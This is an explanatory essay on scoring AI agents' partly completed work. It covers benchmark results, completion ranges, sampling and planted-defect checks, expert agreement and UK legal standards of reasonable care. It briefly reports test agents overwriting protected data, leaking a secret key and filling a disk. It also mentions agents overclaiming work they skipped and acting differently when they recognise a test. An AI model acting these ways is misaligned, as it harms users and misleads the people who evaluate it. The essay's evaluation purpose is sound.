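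Developers often want the intermediate steps scored anyway. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses judge models to mark more than 2,800 subgoals, many of which depend on earlier ones, across over 300 computer tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which checks only the end state. The subgoals help a developer see, for example, whether an agent is failing because it clicks in the wrong place or because it types the wrong thing. The 75.7% measures progress through the tasks, not the share of the result that the user received.

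Partial credit is most misleading when a half-finished change is worse than no change. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move its online appointment book to a new system, and the rubric gives one point for each of ten steps:

1. Open an account with the new system.
2. Export the existing appointments.
3. Import them into the new system.
4. Enter the opening hours.
5. Add the doctors.
6. Set up text reminders.
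7. Make a test booking.
8. Close the old booking system.
9. Remove the old booking link from the clinic's website.
10. Add the new booking link.

The agent completes nine steps and then runs out of time. Patients can no longer book through the old system, and they have no link to the new one.

| Where the agent stops | Weighted share | Online booking |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | Works through the old system |
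| After step 7 | 0.7 | Works through the old system, with the new one ready |
| After step 9 | 0.9 | Does not work |
| After step 10 | 1 | Works through the new system |

If the clinic normally takes 20 online bookings a day at $60 each and nobody notices the problem for two days, it could lose $2,400 in bookings. It would have lost nothing if the agent had never started. The agent that stopped after step 7 did less work but left the clinic much better off. The mixed rule ranks the runs in the same misleading order as the weighted share, with 0.35 for stopping after step 7 and 0.45 for stopping after step 9. Strict completion gives 0 to all three unfinished runs, so it can't distinguish the harmful one from the other two.

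The clinic could add an essential criterion that patients must be able to book online when the agent stops, and set the whole score to zero if the agent breaks it. *Bank-World* treats its mandatory requirements this way. The rule removes the undeserved 0.9, but it still gives the harmful run the same score as doing nothing. To show that the run was worse than nothing, the clinic needs a measure that can be negative:

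net value = value of what the user can now use − cost of any damage

Doing nothing has a net value of zero. The nine-step run is worth about minus $2,400, plus the value of the prepared system once somebody adds the link. These amounts are often rough guesses, but the user usually only needs to know whether the total is positive or negative.

Tests of agents have produced similar damage. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a workbook and instead overwrote a protected row. Another agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. A third noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk. *OSWorld 2.0* records such side effects in separate safety reports that don't change the completion score. This keeps the score a clear measure of how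 much the agent completed, but anyone who reads only the score will miss the damage.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Even a rubric with sensible weights measures only what its criteria cover. Software is a good place to look for gaps, because developers often judge code with automatic tests but also read it before they accept it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two methods in its August 2025 *Research Update*.

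METR chose 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to make each change, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the same changes. METR then ran the tests the developers had written for their own versions on the agent's code. The agent had not been shown these tests, and METR excluded any run in which it had found the developers' solution online.

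The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, one for each of 15 requests, and asked whether a project could merge the code, meaning add it to the official version, without substantial further work. None was ready. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed the tests |
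|---|---|---|
| **The main function is missing or wrong** | 100% | 25% |
| **The agent wrote too few tests of its own** | 91% | 100% |
| **Documentation is missing or below standard** | 89% | 75% |
| **Formatting or type errors** | 73% | 75% |
| **Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain** | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. Code that passed the tests had far fewer errors in the main function than code that failed, but the other faults were about as common in both. The tests were therefore accurate about the part of the job they covered but gave almost no information about the rest.

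METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. This suggests another way to measure partly finished work:

work saved = 1 − (time needed to finish or repair it ÷ time needed to do it from the beginning)

For the submissions that passed, 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took, so the agent had saved roughly two-thirds of the work. The same four submissions scored 100% on the tests and 0% on readiness to merge. If METR's five faults are treated as equal criteria, the submissions met 35% of the criteria on average. The work saved is probably the most useful of these figures to a developer deciding whether to keep the code, because the 35% figure gives equal weight to a missing page of documentation and a broken main function, which take very different amounts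 of time to fix.

The repair time should include the time users spend reading the work, because they can't repair faults they haven't found. The result can be negative if undoing the agent's work takes longer than doing the whole job. The measure leaves out any harm that happens before the repair. The clinic's missing link would take a few minutes to add, so the agent would appear to have saved nearly all the work despite the lost bookings.

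The study is small, and its most striking result is based on the four submissions that passed the tests. If a third of all passing submissions were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in five. The repair times are rough estimates by METR's staff, who were not the projects' developers. METR notes that both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and that better tools or instructions might have improved the basic agent it used. The 38% and the zero come from an old model, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The finding that tests leave out much of what developers want depends less on the model, because it comes from what the tests cover.

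### Whether a reasonable client would accept the work

METR's reviewers had a list of faults to look for, whereas Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) abandoned detailed rubrics in *Remote Labor Index*. They had tried writing one for each project but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For example, a logo can have the right colours, size and file format and still look amateurish.

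The 240 projects in their test cover fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers who originally completed them had taken a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and an evaluator gives its delivery one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's or is much lower in quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
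2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work is acceptable and better overall than the freelancer's.

Three evaluators judge each delivery independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. This is a form of strict completion, since a nearly finished project counts the same as an empty folder, but it rests on one judgment of the whole delivery. Evaluators also explain each verdict in writing, so the developer can see that a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes or that a house changed shape between drawings.

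In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The best rate has since risen to 15.8%, in the Center for AI Safety's later test of Fable 5, so a reasonable client would still reject about five out of six of that model's deliveries. Automation rates give small and large jobs equal weight. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated that freelancers had charged $1,720 for the projects Manus completed, out of $143,991 for all projects. That share is only 1.2% because Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects. It weights each project by its price, which makes it more relevant than the automation rate to a company that wants to know how much of its spending on freelancers an agent could replace.

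Evaluators can judge a whole delivery fairly quickly. They had up to 20 minutes for each one and took 11.4 on average. Their consistency is less certain. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but people who reject nearly everything will often agree regardless of skill. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on the rare good deliveries would be more informative, and it will matter more as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as deliveries become more complex.

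Judging work as a whole could bring back the problem of a user who decides what counts as complete only after seeing the delivery. The Remote Labor Index limits this risk because the brief and the freelancer's version both exist before the agent starts. Most users don't have a finished professional version of the work, but some have a close substitute, such as last year's annual report or a design they already paid for. These users can name it in the brief as the standard to match.

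A user can combine this approach with a rubric. If the work meets every criterion and a reasonable client would still refuse it, the rubric is incomplete, and the user should try to add the missing criterion before the next task. If the work fails a criterion but is still acceptable, that criterion was probably not essential. Whether a client who refuses the work must still pay for part of it is a separate legal question.

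## Judging the parts of the result that cannot be checked directly

The scoring rules require a mark of 1 or 0 for every criterion, so when nobody knows which mark is right, the judge has to guess. The alternative is to keep the unchecked criteria separate and report completion as a range.

### Reporting completion as a range

Suppose a company asks an agent to read 600 supplier contracts, enter each renewal date in a spreadsheet, and write a memo advising which contracts to renegotiate. Using a 100-point rubric, the judge confirms criteria worth 55 points, including a row for every contract, and marks 15 points as failed because the agent left out the notice periods. Nobody has checked whether the dates are right (20 points) or the advice is sound (10 points).

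If v is the share of points confirmed as met and u is the share still unchecked, then:

v ≤ completion ≤ v + u

Completion here is between 55%, if the agent failed every unchecked criterion, and 85%, if it met them all. There is no reason to prefer the midpoint of 70%, because nothing is known about the 30 points that were not checked.

A wide range matters only if a decision depends on where the true score falls within it. If the company would accept anything above 50%, or nothing below 90%, it can already decide. If its threshold is 75%, it needs to check more criteria. If one of the failed criteria was essential, strict completion is 0 regardless of the unchecked criteria.

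Replacing the range with a single number can change which agent appears better:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Points met** | 55 | 65 |
| **Points failed** | 15 | 30 |
| **Points unchecked** | 30 | 5 |
| **Range** | 55% to 85% | 65% to 70% |
| **Score if unchecked points count as met** | 85% | 70% |
| **Score if unchecked points count as failed** | 55% | 65% |
| **Score if the judge leaves out unchecked points** | 79% | 68% |

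Counting unchecked criteria as met favours the agent whose work is harder to check and rewards agents for leaving thin records. Counting them as failed favours the agent with the better log, even if the logs differ only because of the software that saved them. Leaving them out assumes that the agent met unchecked criteria as often as checked ones, which is doubtful when the unchecked criteria are harder. The two agents' ranges of possible scores overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which agent did more.

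### Letting the judge withhold a verdict

A judge model can report a range only if it is allowed to abstain. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) designed a scoring method around this option. They tested it mainly on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks for agents that use tools. Each task has an official verifier, a program that tests the files the agent leaves behind.

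The researchers wrote one set of rules for what counts as a valid criterion. A language model then used these rules to derive criteria from each task's instructions and verifier, without seeing any agent's attempt. Each criterion had to quote the instructions word for word, and a simple program rejected any criterion whose quotation did not appear in them. The model produced 713 criteria, a median of eight per task. The verifier already had a test for 82.3% of them, a programmer could have written a test for another 14.9%, and the remaining 2.8% required judgment. Requiring quotations makes it harder for the model to invent requirements, but doesn't stop it from overlooking some.

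A second model reads the agent's log and marks each criterion "yes", "no" or "abstain". It may rely on file contents and tool outputs in the log, but not on the agent's claims. The score is the number of criteria met divided by the number decided. Qin and colleagues separately report "evidence coverage", the share of criteria that the judge could decide. For the points in the contract example, the method would give a score of 55 ÷ 70, or 79%, with coverage of 70%. Multiplying the score by the coverage gives the confirmed 55%, and the undecided 30% is the width of the range. Someone who saw only the 79% would not know that the true figure could be as low as 55%.

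Five people judged 96 attempts at 12 tasks without being told the official outcomes. When they said which of two attempts was better, the checklist score matched their choice 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a judge model that gave each attempt one overall score. The correlation between the checklist score and people's ratings of progress was only 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.63).

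How often the judge abstains depends on what the log contains. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it abstained on 42.1% of the criteria. Qin and colleagues compared a successful attempt with a failed one for each bug. Both attempts received the same score in 58 of the 74 pairs they could score. In one pair, the judge marked all three criteria as met for both attempts, and only the official tests showed that one of the repairs didn't work.

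Qin and colleagues also tried counting every abstention as a failure. The average gap between the scores of passing and failing attempts grew from 0.338 to 0.445, but this doesn't show that the score became more accurate, because this version of the score already used the official outcome. If an attempt passed, a program changed every criterion covered by the verifier's tests to "yes", including any on which the judge had abstained. The new rule therefore lowered mainly the scores of failed attempts. The researchers kept their original rule because a lack of evidence doesn't show that the agent failed.

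### Sampling, planted defects and repetition

The company can narrow its range by choosing 30 of the 600 contracts at random and comparing their renewal dates with the spreadsheet. If a share p of all the dates is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen contracts is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

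(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 30, the limit is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. If 10% or more of the dates were wrong, a sample of 30 with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 10%.

If the rubric awards its 20 points for dates in proportion to the share that is correct, the agent has earned at least 18 of them, at the same level of confidence. The range narrows from 55%–85% to 73%–85%. At five minutes per contract, the check takes two and a half hours.

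A clean sample of 30 still allows for almost 60 wrong dates in the full set. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 contracts under the same rule, while one error among the 30 would raise it to about 15%. The sample must also be random, because the first 30 rows may be the ones the agent completed before it began to run out of time. If the criterion is that every date must be correct, a sample can show that the agent failed but can't show that it succeeded. Sampling also treats all errors alike, so the company should check its few largest contracts whether or not they are in the sample.

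Random samples are inefficient for finding rare omissions. The company can instead *plant defects*, which means adding known problems and counting how many the agent finds. Suppose the agent also has to flag contracts that renew automatically. Before the run, the company adds 20 invented contracts with automatic renewal clauses to a copy of the files. If the agent flags 16 of them, it has caught 80%. If it also flags 40 real contracts, those are probably about 80% of the real total, so there are about 50 and the agent missed about 10.

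This estimate is rough because, with 20 planted contracts, the agent's true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so it may have missed as few as two real contracts or as many as 31. Somebody also has to write convincing contracts and remove them afterwards. If the invented clauses are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will make the agent look better than it is, and an agent that recognises them as a test may search more carefully than usual. OverclaimBench, a test of agents' reports on their own work, also plants defects.

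Planted errors can test the judge too. Qin and colleagues took 218 criteria that their judge model had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its mark to "no" in 73.5% of cases, or 78.1% counting abstentions, so it still accepted the wrong value more than a fifth of the time. The lower end of a completion range relies on checks like these, so even the "confirmed" 55% could be too high.

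The company can also have a second agent or a person repeat the work without seeing the first version. Wherever the two spreadsheets differ, at least one is wrong, so the company can look up only those contracts. If each version had errors in 5% of its dates and the errors were independent, the company would have to open nearly 60 contracts instead of 600. Both versions would be wrong on only one or two contracts, and even then the two wrong dates would often differ.

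Repeating a task can miss errors because the runs may not be independent. For example, two runs of the same model may both read 03/04 as 3 April when the contract means 4 March. A different model or a person is less likely to repeat the mistake, though a person costs much more. In MacAgentBench, the best agent had mixed results over four attempts on 26.6% of the tasks, where comparing attempts could expose a problem. On the 14.8% that it never solved, the attempts might agree and all be wrong. Repetition is also a poor check on the memo, because two different sets of recommendations can both be sound.

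### Blind comparison by experts

For work like the memo, the company can ask an expert to compare the agent's version with a professional's, without saying which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test the AI company OpenAI built around this method, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each.

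The main scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the relevant occupation sees the request, any files that came with it, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work and explains the ranking. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's.

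The experts could sometimes guess who had produced the work. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A company running its own comparison could put both memos into the same template, which would hide differences in layout but not in wording.

Expert time is the main cost. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 for doing the task. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, but when Patwardhan and colleagues added the time to review its work and redo whatever the expert rejected, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as having a professional do everything. Blind comparison is therefore hard to justify for a single memo unless its advice is important.

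An expert's preference also doesn't show whether work is acceptable. The researchers asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. Experts can also miss a factual error in the version they prefer, since they may not check every figure.

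GDPval scores have risen quickly. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2.

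Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adaptation of GDPval. On the usual scale of Elo, a rating system from chess, that gap means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

A high GDPval score also doesn't mean a model will do well at every kind of work. Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index accepted only 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since GDPval mostly tests self-contained office work and includes all the necessary context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

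### How much experts agree

A score based on expert opinion means little if another expert would have given a different one. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two experts agree, but some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each expert accepted work at random but at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

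Suppose two experts each decide whether to accept the same 100 memos:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 memos, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the memos and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

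If both experts had reviewed 100 memos and both had rejected 90, both had accepted two, and each had accepted four that the other rejected, they would have agreed 92% of the time. Kappa would have been only 0.29, because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Such chance agreement may also account for the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%.

Patwardhan and colleagues use a different measure. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the agent's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between verdicts H₁ and H₂ is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, so a tie and a preference for either side count as half agreement. By this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. The researchers considered Cohen's kappa less suitable because the three verdicts have an order, though weighted kappa can account for order. For a rough comparison, if the experts had never declared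 ties and had chosen each side half the time, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa about 0.42.

This disagreement limits how accurate any score can appear. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better and that each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708, so q ≈ 0.82

On these assumptions, even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which should be compared with 82% instead of 100%. If the experts' errors are independent, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so extra opinions would help.

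Adding more experts doesn't correct a bias they share. If most of them favour attractive formatting over sound analysis, a larger panel will repeat that preference more consistently. The automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, may also be biased. It matched the experts less well on work from OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output higher. Experts agreed more about the work of weak models, which is easy to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as agents improve.

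Narrower questions may help experts agree. The people who rated overall progress for Qin and colleagues reached only 0.466 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa on which 1 also means perfect agreement. They agreed perfectly on individual criteria, but only 12 criteria had two ratings. The company could replace "the advice is sound" with a question such as whether the memo recommends renegotiating the contracts with the largest price increases. If the experts still disagree, the memo's 10 points should remain unchecked, and the range stays at 73% to 85%.

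### When the process is the main evidence

Sometimes none of these methods narrows the range much. Suppose a user asks an agent whether anyone has patented a design, and the agent reports that nobody has. The answer contains no list of items to sample, and the user can't plant a patent in a public database. A second search may miss the same patent. An expert would have to repeat the search to judge the answer. If the only criterion is whether the answer is correct, the completion range is 0% to 100%.

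The log is then the best evidence available. It can show which databases the agent searched, what terms it used, and whether it opened the patents that looked similar. A complete log can also show that a claim has no basis. If the agent searched only American patents, it had no grounds for saying that no patent existed anywhere. If the agent with the 600 contracts opened only 560 of them and had no other source for the dates, it must have guessed the dates for the other 40. The company should check those 40 before it takes a random sample of the rest.

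Even a thorough search can't prove that the patent doesn't exist. A log may also reveal little about the result. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who read only the logs rated progress at an average of 8.86 out of 10 for successful attempts and 7.88 for failed ones. In one failed attempt at a spreadsheet task, the log supported all nine criteria, yet the official verifier rejected the saved file. A poor process doesn't prove that the result is wrong either, as the Lucky Passes among coding agents show.

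A good process should therefore make the user more confident in the result, but the judge should not mark an unchecked criterion as met. The gain in confidence depends on how often similar work has turned out to be right. If a law firm later checked 50 patent searches that agents had done with equal care and found that 45 had missed nothing, it could reasonably put the chance that a similar search is correct at around 90%. Without such a history, a judge can score the process from its log but can't convert that score into a probability that the answer is correct. The judge should report the quality of the process separately from the correctness of the answer, for example by writing that the search was careful but nobody has confirmed its answer.

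## Reasonable care and skill as a test of how the work was done

A judge needs a standard of care to decide whether a patent search was careful. The law requires doctors, engineers and other people who can't guarantee their results to work with reasonable care and skill. A judge can use the same test to distinguish an agent that failed despite competent work from one that made avoidable mistakes.

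### The rule for services

Section 49 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to use reasonable care and skill in any service it supplies to a consumer. This requirement is a term of every such contract, even if nobody wrote it down. Section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 sets the same standard and still covers services that one business supplies to another.

According to the official *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, the test concerns how the business carried out the service. A business that worked carelessly has broken the contract "whatever the end result". An electrician who leaves without testing a new circuit has therefore broken the contract even if the circuit works. If the electrician tests the circuit properly and a hidden defect in a switch causes a fault a week later, the work still meets section 49, though the customer may have a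 separate claim about the switch.

The Act leaves reasonable care and skill undefined so that the standard can vary between industries and courts can keep developing it. According to the notes, industry standards, codes of practice and price all help to set the level. An expensive specialist gardener who doesn't cut and treat the grass to the industry standard has probably failed the test. A customer might expect less care from a quick, cheap repair than from a thorough, costly one.

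For an agent's work, the equivalent of an industry standard is whatever rules govern the task, such as accounting rules for a set of books or a software project's instructions to contributors. The equivalent of price is the money and time the user allowed. A user who gives an agent ten minutes to compare hotels can't expect it to read every review. A small budget reduces how thorough the work must be, but it doesn't excuse dishonesty, such as claiming to have done work that the agent skipped.

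### How courts decide what was reasonable

English courts take the standard for skilled work from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that causes a seizure. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or warned him of the risk, and the staff had done little to hold him still. The expert witnesses disagreed about this care, according to *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims. Bolam's own expert called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and said he always warned his patients. Others thought a warning unnecessary, and some considered the relaxant dangerous, possibly fatal.

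Mr Justice McNair told the jury to compare the doctor with "the ordinary skilled man exercising and professing to have that special skill", not with an ordinary member of the public. The claimant has to show that no respectable body of opinion in the profession would accept what the defendant did. *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*, a case summary, records that it isn't enough to show that another expert would have given a different answer. The jury found for the hospital.

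This rule helps anyone who grades agents, because graders tend to prefer their own methods. A judge who would have searched the databases in a different order has no reason to mark an agent down if competent researchers use both orders. The same caution applies to automatic comparisons. Sahoo and colleagues judged coding runs against a map of routes taken by other successful runs, so a sensible route that no earlier run had tried might score too low.

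Under the *Bolam* test, a profession can excuse its own bad habits. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995), an article in a Singapore law journal, argued that courts should resume deciding what doctors owe their patients. The House of Lords partly did so in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor had not come when nurses called her about him. She said she would not have put in a breathing tube even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed.

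Patrick's family lost, because the trial judge had been entitled to accept that responsible doctors might not have used a tube. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson also held that a court can reject professional opinion, even from distinguished experts, if nobody can show that it is reasonable or responsible. He expected this to happen only in rare cases, according to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a summary for surveyors. The Bolam test therefore survived, as the title of a 1998 note on the case, *The Bolam Test Lives On*, suggests.

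An evaluator will probably need to apply *Bolitho* more often than the courts do. In METR's study of software changes, nearly all of the agent's submissions contained too few tests. If most agents leave out tests, an agent that does so is following normal practice, but the practice has no good justification when a test takes a minute to write and the user will rely on the code.

A professional can also promise more than reasonable care and skill. In *Greaves & Co v Baynham Meikle & Partners*, a 1975 Court of Appeal case, the oil company Duckhams had hired the contractor Greaves to build a warehouse where fork-lift trucks would move drums of oil. Greaves hired a firm of structural engineers to design the floor. The building method was new to England, and a British Standards pamphlet warned designers to make sure that moving loads would not cause harmful vibrations. The engineers knew about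 the trucks but did not act on the warning. The floor began to crack after a few months, and repairs were estimated at up to £100,000.

In *Greaves & Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham, Meikle & Partners*, reported in the Estates Gazette, Lord Denning explained that professionals do not normally promise a result. But these engineers had discussed the floor's purpose with the contractor in such detail that the court found an implied promise that the floor would bear the trucks. All three judges stressed that their conclusion rested on the particular facts and did not set a rule for every engineer.

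The same reasoning applies to what a supplier tells a customer about an agent. If a company learns exactly what a customer needs and says its agent will produce an error-free tax return, the customer can fairly judge the work by whether the return has errors, even though tax advice normally requires only reasonable care.

*Greaves* also shows that a warning changes what a careful person would do without changing the standard of care. The trial judge had said that the engineers' knowledge of the vibration problem placed them under a "higher duty" than other professionals. Lord Denning disagreed, because every professional has the same duty of reasonable care and skill. A careful engineer who has read about vibration will check for it, and an agent whose brief mentions duplicate records should look for duplicates.

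In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow, sets a similar standard for people and companies that act on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI. Section 8.08 requires an agent to be as careful, competent and diligent as "agents in similar circumstances" normally are. Those circumstances include any special skill or knowledge the agent has, and an agent who claims a special skill must work to the standard normal for people who have it. The parties can agree on a different standard. Section 8.08 was written for human agents, such as brokers and company officers, so it is an open question who counts as "agents in similar circumstances" when software does the work.

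### Judging conduct by what the agent could have known

A judge who knows that a job went badly tends to see the decisions behind it as worse than they were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, students read about medical decisions and money gambles, learned how each turned out, and rated the decision or the person who made it.

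In one description, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but the operation killed 8% of patients. His doctor went ahead, and the man recovered in one version and died in the other. The doctor's choice was equally sound in both. The man could expect about ten more years without surgery and an average of about 13.8 years (0.92 × 15) with it. Yet the students generally rated the thinking behind decisions as better when the outcome was good. They also rated the people who made those decisions as more competent and were more willing to let them decide on their behalf. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

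An agent's decisions should likewise be judged separately from their results. If an agent books a connection that passengers miss one time in 50 and the user misses it, the decision was no worse than if the flight had arrived on time. Reviewers can judge the process before they learn whether the result was right, or one person can read the log while another inspects the result. A judge model can assess the process and the result in separate sessions.

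The result can still be a useful clue, because a judge reading a log often can't tell what the agent overlooked, whereas the students had all the information that the doctor had. The cracks in the warehouse floor gave the contractor good reason to look for a design mistake, but they didn't prove carelessness, because the engineers blamed shrinking concrete and the court had to rule on the cause. A judge who starts from a bad result should look for where the agent went wrong, then ask whether a careful worker would have avoided the mistake without knowing the outcome.

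What an agent could have known includes anything it could easily have looked up. The engineers could not have defended themselves by saying they hadn't read the pamphlet. If the British Standards Institution had published its warning a year after they finished the design, their position would have been much stronger. A judge can expect an agent to know what is in the brief, what is in the files and websites it can access, and what any competent person in the field knows. It is harder to hold an agent responsible for obscure knowledge from its training data, because nobody can reliably tell from a log whether the model had it.

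### Whom the law binds

Neither section 49 nor the *Restatement* places a duty on an AI agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms for England and Wales on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Under the statement, as summarised in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*, an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. An employer can be liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

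The duty of care therefore falls on the people and businesses that use or supply the agent. A professional who uses AI must do so with reasonable skill and care. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists failures that the Taskforce considers potentially negligent, including using a system without testing whether it suits the task, not understanding its limits, and not supervising it. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, concludes that "Bolam still applies" when doctors use AI.

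A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. According to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026), the test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used it. The Taskforce gives the example of an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies in more transactions than a person could review. The same reasoning applies to an agent's choice of tools. An agent that adds up 600 figures by reading them, when it could run a program, is working below the standard its tools make possible.

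A business usually can't avoid liability by blaming the machine or its maker. In *Greaves*, the contractor accepted that it was liable to Duckhams for an unsuitable building, although outside engineers had designed the floor. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes a similar rule for duties that can't legally be delegated. A public hospital trust, for example, can't escape its duty to a patient by arguing that a developer supplied a faulty AI tool. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) explains that California's AB 316 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing simply that the system acted autonomously.

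The business is less certain to recover its losses from the developer. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. An autonomous agent that runs on a general-purpose model fits both descriptions. Much will depend on the contract. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though these businesses are often less able to prevent the harm.

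The Taskforce's statement does not bind courts, and judges have had little chance to test it. When it appeared, no English court had ruled on a company's liability for what its chatbot says. The Taskforce referred to a Canadian decision that held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statements. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* quotes the Law Society, which represents solicitors, on the remaining uncertainty about standalone AI software and about harm without evidence of negligence.

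That last gap matters because a court asks whether a business took reasonable care, for example by choosing a suitable agent, testing it and supervising it, while an evaluator asks whether the work is as good as care and skill would produce. A business could do everything a court expects and still deliver work in which the agent skipped half the files. An evaluator can mark that work as careless without deciding whether anyone is legally at fault.

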